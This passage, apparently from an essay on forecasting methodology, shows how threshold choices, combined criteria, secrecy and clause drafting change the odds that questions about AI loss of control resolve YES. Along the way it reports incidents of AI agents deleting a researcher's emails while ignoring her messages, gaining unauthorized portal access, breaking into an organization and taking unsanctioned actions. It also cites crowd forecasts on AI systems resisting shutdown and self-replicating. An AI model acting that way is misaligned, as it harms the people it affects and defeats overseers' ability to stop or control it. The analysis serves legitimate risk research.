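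A forecaster who gives each of the two curves a 50% chance should put the 7-day question at about 37%. That figure averages 74% under the heavy-tailed curve and almost zero under the other, so it doesn't represent mild doubt about whether the event will happen. A YES would make her nearly certain that the tail is heavy, while a NO would lower her probability of a heavy tail to 21%. She would probably learn nothing about the tail from the 24-hour question, because both curves make a YES almost inevitable.

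The formula also gives the median time for an open-ended question to correctly resolve YES, ln 2 / (λp). For the 7-day threshold, this is about a year under the heavy tail and more than 1,000 years under the exponential curve. In the exponential case, a false YES would usually come first, even if resolvers made a mistake in only one incident in 1,000.

Nobody knows λ, and uncertainty about it lowers the chance of a YES. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be one incident a year or 19. The average is still ten, but the chance of a YES on the 7-day question under the heavy tail falls from 74% to 52%. Because the chance was already high at ten incidents a year, the higher rate raises it by much less than the lower rate reduces it. The rate is also unlikely to stay constant as companies run more agents. This is easier to handle, because a forecaster can replace λT with the total number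 of incidents she expects before the deadline.

She also has to count incidents as the question does. If she counts the AI Security Institute's 19 unsanctioned actions separately, the formula treats them as 19 independent chances to meet the threshold, even though one decision by the institute ended all the runs.

Finally, a resolver can use only the incidents that become public. If v is the share of qualifying incidents that outsiders can verify before the question closes, the formula becomes:

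P(YES by T) = 1 − exp(−λpvT)

Under the same heavy tail, if v is 1/5, the chance of a YES falls from 99.9% to 74% on the 24-hour question and from 74% to 23% on the 7-day question. Secrecy therefore lowers the chance of a YES more when few incidents can satisfy the question. A question with p = 1/3 and v = 1/5 has the same chance of a YES as one with p = 1/15 and full publicity, so readers can't tell from the forecast alone whether forecasters expect few long incidents or many hidden ones.

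The value of v may rise with severity, as Gruetzemacher suggests for catastrophes. But a week-long struggle with an agent that did no damage might embarrass its operator without attracting anyone else's attention. Reporting delays also shorten the period a question effectively covers. If companies take six months to publish, a two-year question covers only 18 months of incidents, unless its writer leaves time at the end for late reports.

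### Joining criteria with "and" and "or"

Question writers often combine criteria instead of raising one threshold. Suppose that 30% of incidents involve a failed shutdown, 20% require outside help and 25% involve unauthorized acquisition. If the three criteria are independent, the share of incidents that meets all of them is:

0.30 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 1.5%

The share that meets at least one of the three criteria is 58% (1 − 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75), and the share that meets at least two is 15.5%. Changing a single word can therefore turn a question that almost any year would satisfy into one that most years would not, even with the same criteria.

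Independence is a poor assumption, because an agent that has spread to other people's machines is probably both harder to stop and more likely to need outside help. Suppose that one incident in five involves such an agent, and that these incidents meet the three criteria 90%, 70% and 80% of the time, respectively. The other incidents meet them much less often, which keeps the overall shares at 30%, 20% and 25%. The table compares this case with independence and with complete overlap, where every incident that meets a rarer criterion also meets the more common ones. The chance of a YES again assumes 20 incidents over two years.

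| Rule | Independent | Partly correlated | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.5% of incidents, 26% chance of YES | 10%, 87% | 20%, 98% |
| At least two | 15.5%, 95% | 21%, 98% | 25%, 99% |
| Any one | 58%, over 99.9% | 44%, over 99.9% | 30%, 99.8% |

Correlation matters most for "all three", raising the chance of a YES from 26% to 87%. Someone who multiplies the shares together and ignores correlation will badly underestimate how often a demanding question resolves YES.

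The criteria could also be negatively correlated. The OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal gained access it shouldn't have had, but nobody tried to stop it. The agent that deleted a safety researcher's emails ignored her messages but acquired nothing. If such cases are typical, fewer than 1.5% of incidents would meet all three criteria. A handful of incidents is too few to show which pattern is more common, so a question writer who wants a predictable threshold is safer requiring "at least two" of the three.

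A question that joins criteria with "and" should also specify that *one* incident must meet them all. Otherwise, a failed shutdown in March, a rescue by a cloud provider in June and a stolen account in October could together resolve the question YES. If the criteria are independent and there are 20 incidents, the chance that every criterion is met by at least one incident is 97%, while the chance that a single incident meets all three is 26%.

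McCaslin and colleagues suggest using "and" to combine several weak signals that would be convincing together, and "or" when a strong signal would miss too many relevant cases by itself. The experts they interviewed mostly preferred "and". Of the 25 questions about AI alignment (whether AI systems pursue the goals people intend), ten combined different themes in a new way, and eight of those ten used "and". The interviewers also noticed that the experts tended to propose dramatic, improbable events over likelier, duller ones.

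### How far an answer would move anyone's beliefs

Very improbable events often make poor questions, as do near-certain ones, because people learn little from an answer they already expect. Let U be a larger outcome that a forecaster cares about, such as human extinction caused by AI before 2100. If her beliefs are consistent, her current estimate is an average of the estimates she would hold after each answer:

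P(U) = P(YES) × P(U given YES) + P(NO) × P(U given NO)

P(U given YES) can't be higher than P(U) / P(YES). If a forecaster gives extinction (U) a 10% chance and YES a 99% chance, a YES can raise her estimate of extinction to at most 10.1%. A NO might change her estimate much more, but she gives it only a 1% chance.

McCaslin and colleagues turned this into a score, the value of information. For each answer, they measured the distance between the forecaster's old estimate b and her new estimate a, using a standard quantity called Kullback–Leibler divergence:

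D = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

They then averaged D over the two answers, weighted by how likely she thought each one was, and divided this average by the value of learning U itself to get a percentage. 100% would mean that she learns everything about U from the answer to the question, and 0% that she learns nothing.

Here are three invented questions for someone who starts at 10%:

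| Chance of YES | Her estimate after YES | Her estimate after NO | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10.05% | 5% | 0.05% |
| 40% | 16% | 6% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 9.96% | 0.16% |

A YES on the 0.1% question would be terrifying, but it is so unlikely that the question scores far below the 40% one.

To test real questions, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and wrote 75 questions from their suggestions. Eight superforecasters screened the questions at about a minute each, and the 13 that survived went into longer surveys. The superforecasters were asked to spend about 20 minutes on each. Eleven experts rated random subsets, which left four to six expert ratings per question. Some of the results were:

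| Question | Chance of YES (superforecasters) | Score (superforecasters) | Score (experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the response barely reduces the risk (by 2050) | 6% | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI systems block many people from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs (by 2030) | 16% | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| A developer tries to disable its own AI after power-seeking behaviour (by 2050) | 38% | 1.59% | 3.00% |
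| An AI system from a top company behaves deceptively (by 2030) | 32% | 0.98% | 0.85% |
| AI systems buy over $1 million of goods or services a year on their own (by 2030) | 35% | 0.02% | 0.98% |

The purchasing question shows that a middling probability isn't enough to make a question informative. The superforecasters were very unsure whether it would resolve YES, but either answer would have barely changed their view of extinction. A question writer should first find an event that would change people's minds, then adjust the threshold.

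The top of the table is only weak evidence for very strict thresholds. The question about a million deaths scored highest with only a 6% chance of a YES, but one strong opinion lifted the average. The same thing happened with the question about blocked access. One superforecaster gave that question a 0.5% chance of a YES but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% after a YES. That person's score was 25%, and the other seven averaged only about 0.5%.

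The result for the power-seeking question was more robust. When McCaslin and colleagues repeatedly resampled the superforecasters' answers, this question scored higher than the other long-range questions 87% of the time, but no difference between individual questions was statistically significant. It is the only question in the table that directly concerns an operator trying to stop an AI.

The comparison with existing platforms was clearer. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews scored on average nine times as high as popular ones from Metaculus and Manifold (p = 0.025). A popular question about whether a language model would beat a top chess player scored 0.00%. Forecasting sites don't choose questions for how informative they are about extinction, so the low scores are a weaker criticism of them than they seem.

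Seven superforecasters also considered every combination of answers to four of the best questions, including the one on power-seeking. Their estimate of extinction risk as a group would rise to 10.7 times its current level if all four resolved YES, and fall to 0.3 times that level if all four resolved NO. Four NO answers would therefore be informative, provided that the events had a real chance of happening and that somebody would have noticed them.

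Even a good question may do little to settle a disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in 2023. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 went from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median pair of participants disagreed by 22.7 percentage points. The institute expected one of the best questions from the project to narrow that gap by only about 1.2 points when it resolves in 2030.

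This result suggests that even a well-chosen threshold may not end the debate. The question may still be useful, because an answer can change what each side believes without bringing the two sides together. For at least half of each group, some question was at least 5–10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe would happen. But the institute doesn't know how the answers to different questions are correlated, so nobody can simply add up their effects.

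A good short-term record also doesn't settle whose long-term forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked forecasts from 2022 on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, so the results gave no reason to prefer either group's estimates for 2100.

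### Crowd prices for differently worded events

AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* collects crowd forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold, including several on loss of control. AI Digest last updated them on 26 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. The deadlines run from late 2026 to early 2031, which makes the raw percentages hard to compare. Rearranging the rate formula helps:

implied events per year = −ln(1 − P) / T

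| Event | Forecast | Deadline | Implied events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system resists shutdown | 42% | January 2027 | About 1 |
| Small AI models self-replicate on smart devices | 47% | June 2027 | About 0.65 |
| Loss of control causes over $100 million in damage | 21% | December 2026 | About 0.5 |
| An AI system self-replicates on the internet like a virus | 82% | January 2030 | About 0.5 |
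| AI models replicate and survive in the wild | 67% | December 2029 | About 0.3 |
| A frontier model copies out its weights and runs elsewhere | 16% | March 2027 | About 0.25 |
| Rogue AI emerges | 21% | Before 2031 | About 0.05 |

(The years come from the order of AI Digest's list, which gives only a month beside each forecast.)

Some of the differences make sense. Replicating *and surviving* is rarer than replicating, and a frontier model's weights are harder to move and run than a small model's. The implied rates for the internet virus and $100 million of damage are about the same, although the virus's raw percentage is almost four times as high because it has three more years to appear.

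AI Digest's question on rogue AI stands at 21%. A year earlier, traders on Manifold had put a public "rogue AI" incident by 2029 at 89%, even though their market had the earlier deadline. Such a large gap probably reflects what each question counts as rogue, though the two crowds may also disagree about AI. AI Digest also lists a "massive catastrophe" caused by AI at 39% by January 2030, which is consistent with its rogue AI forecast only if many catastrophes wouldn't involve a rogue system.

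Different people made these forecasts about different events, so comparing them isn't a controlled test of wording. The short labels can also mislead. "AI agents operate autonomously without shutdown", forecast at 74% by December 2027, could mean that agents defy their operators or just that nobody has a reason to switch them off. To isolate the effect of a threshold, a platform could randomly assign forecasters to versions of the same question with thresholds of one, three or seven days.

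The forecasters also didn't know about incidents that had already happened. By 26 June, Claude had broken into a real organization and an OpenAI agent had entered the Medicare portal, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had discovered this. So they were estimating what would become public as well as what AI systems would do.

### When extra clauses lead away from the headline

All these estimates assume that forecasters and resolvers agree about which events count. Question writers add clauses to secure that agreement, but some forecasters argue that this goes too far, because more detailed criteria are more likely to give a different answer from the headline question, which is what most people wanted answered.

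Kalshi, a US-regulated prediction market, asked whether student loan debt would be forgiven. Its rules defined how broad the relief had to be, but they also required it to come through a law or an executive order. The government announced relief by another route, and many traders who had correctly predicted the announcement lost money. The rules were clear, but their writers probably meant the clause to identify the event and didn't notice that it excluded one of the ways the event could happen.

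Kalshi had a worse dispute in 2026 over whether Ali Khamenei would be "out" as Iran's Supreme Leader. People had traded $54 million on the contract when an American and Israeli airstrike killed him, according to Protos' *Kalshi uses 'death carve-out' to avoid paying out on Ali Khamenei ousting*. The fine print ruled out a payout if he died in office. Kalshi made the serious argument that paying out on deaths could reward assassins, but a former official asks in OutKick's *Kalshi Owes Bettors $54 Million On Ayatollah Khamenei's Death* how else an 86-year-old theocrat would lose power. Kalshi refunded bets, fees and losses, reportedly at a cost of about $2.2 million.

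A rival's rule would probably have given the opposite answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, written before the airstrike, quotes a Polymarket contract that counted Khamenei as out if he resigned, was detained or "otherwise loses his position", which easily covers death. The rule also applied if he was "prevented from fulfilling his duties", which would include some trivial cases. *Mantic Monday* gives the example of his being stuck in a lift for half an hour.

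Questions about AI could easily repeat Kalshi's mistake of excluding the most obvious way for Khamenei to leave office. Many question writers exclude tests and evaluations, but the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's break-ins and the AI Security Institute's case all began in evaluations, so this clause might rule out the most common known route to the event. It would be better to exclude events that stay inside a test environment and count those that reach real systems.

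Short criteria can also lead to disputes over wording. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) describes a dispute over whether an interim agreement satisfied the word "permanent". "Uncontrolled" or "autonomous" could cause similar disputes in a question about AI. Defining the term doesn't always help. Astral Codex Ten describes a Polymarket contract on an American invasion of Venezuela, which defined an invasion as an offensive "intended to establish control" over territory. American forces bombed the country and captured its president, but the contract resolved NO because they didn't seem to be trying to hold territory. A clause about an AI system's intentions would be even harder to apply.

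A simple model shows why a few clauses help and many may not. Suppose that a question with no clauses resolves wrongly 20% of the time because of ambiguity, and that each clause removes 30% of the remaining ambiguity. Suppose also that each clause has a 3% chance of excluding an event its writer meant to include. Adding the two risks together gives:

| Number of clauses | Risk from ambiguity | Risk from a bad exclusion | Total |
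|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 3 | 7% | 9% | 16% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 26% | 27% |

The numbers are invented, and a writer who checks each clause against past incidents could lower the 3% a lot. But the first few clauses usually cover the most likely disputes, while later ones cover remote possibilities and still add their own risk. Long criteria also take longer to write and read, so writers produce fewer questions and fewer people are willing to answer them.

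Astral Codex Ten defends Polymarket and Kalshi by arguing that nobody can specify every possible state of the world beforehand. Polymarket resolves about 1,000 markets a month and Kalshi nearly 5,000, so a few bad resolutions are unsurprising. This is a good defence of prediction markets in general, but it is weaker for loss of control, where a strict question might have only one qualifying event in a decade and a single bad clause could spoil the whole record.

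Question writers could publish the intent of a question next to its criteria and state which prevails if they conflict. Letting the intent prevail would have protected the traders in the student-loan market, but it gives the resolver more discretion, so forecasters would again have to predict the resolver's judgement. A narrower rule would apply the criteria to every case they clearly cover and use the intent only for the rest. Traders would still lose money on a badly drafted exclusion under that rule, so the writer should put any important exclusion in the headline. "Will Khamenei leave office alive?" would have attracted fewer bets, but it would have made the exclusion clear.
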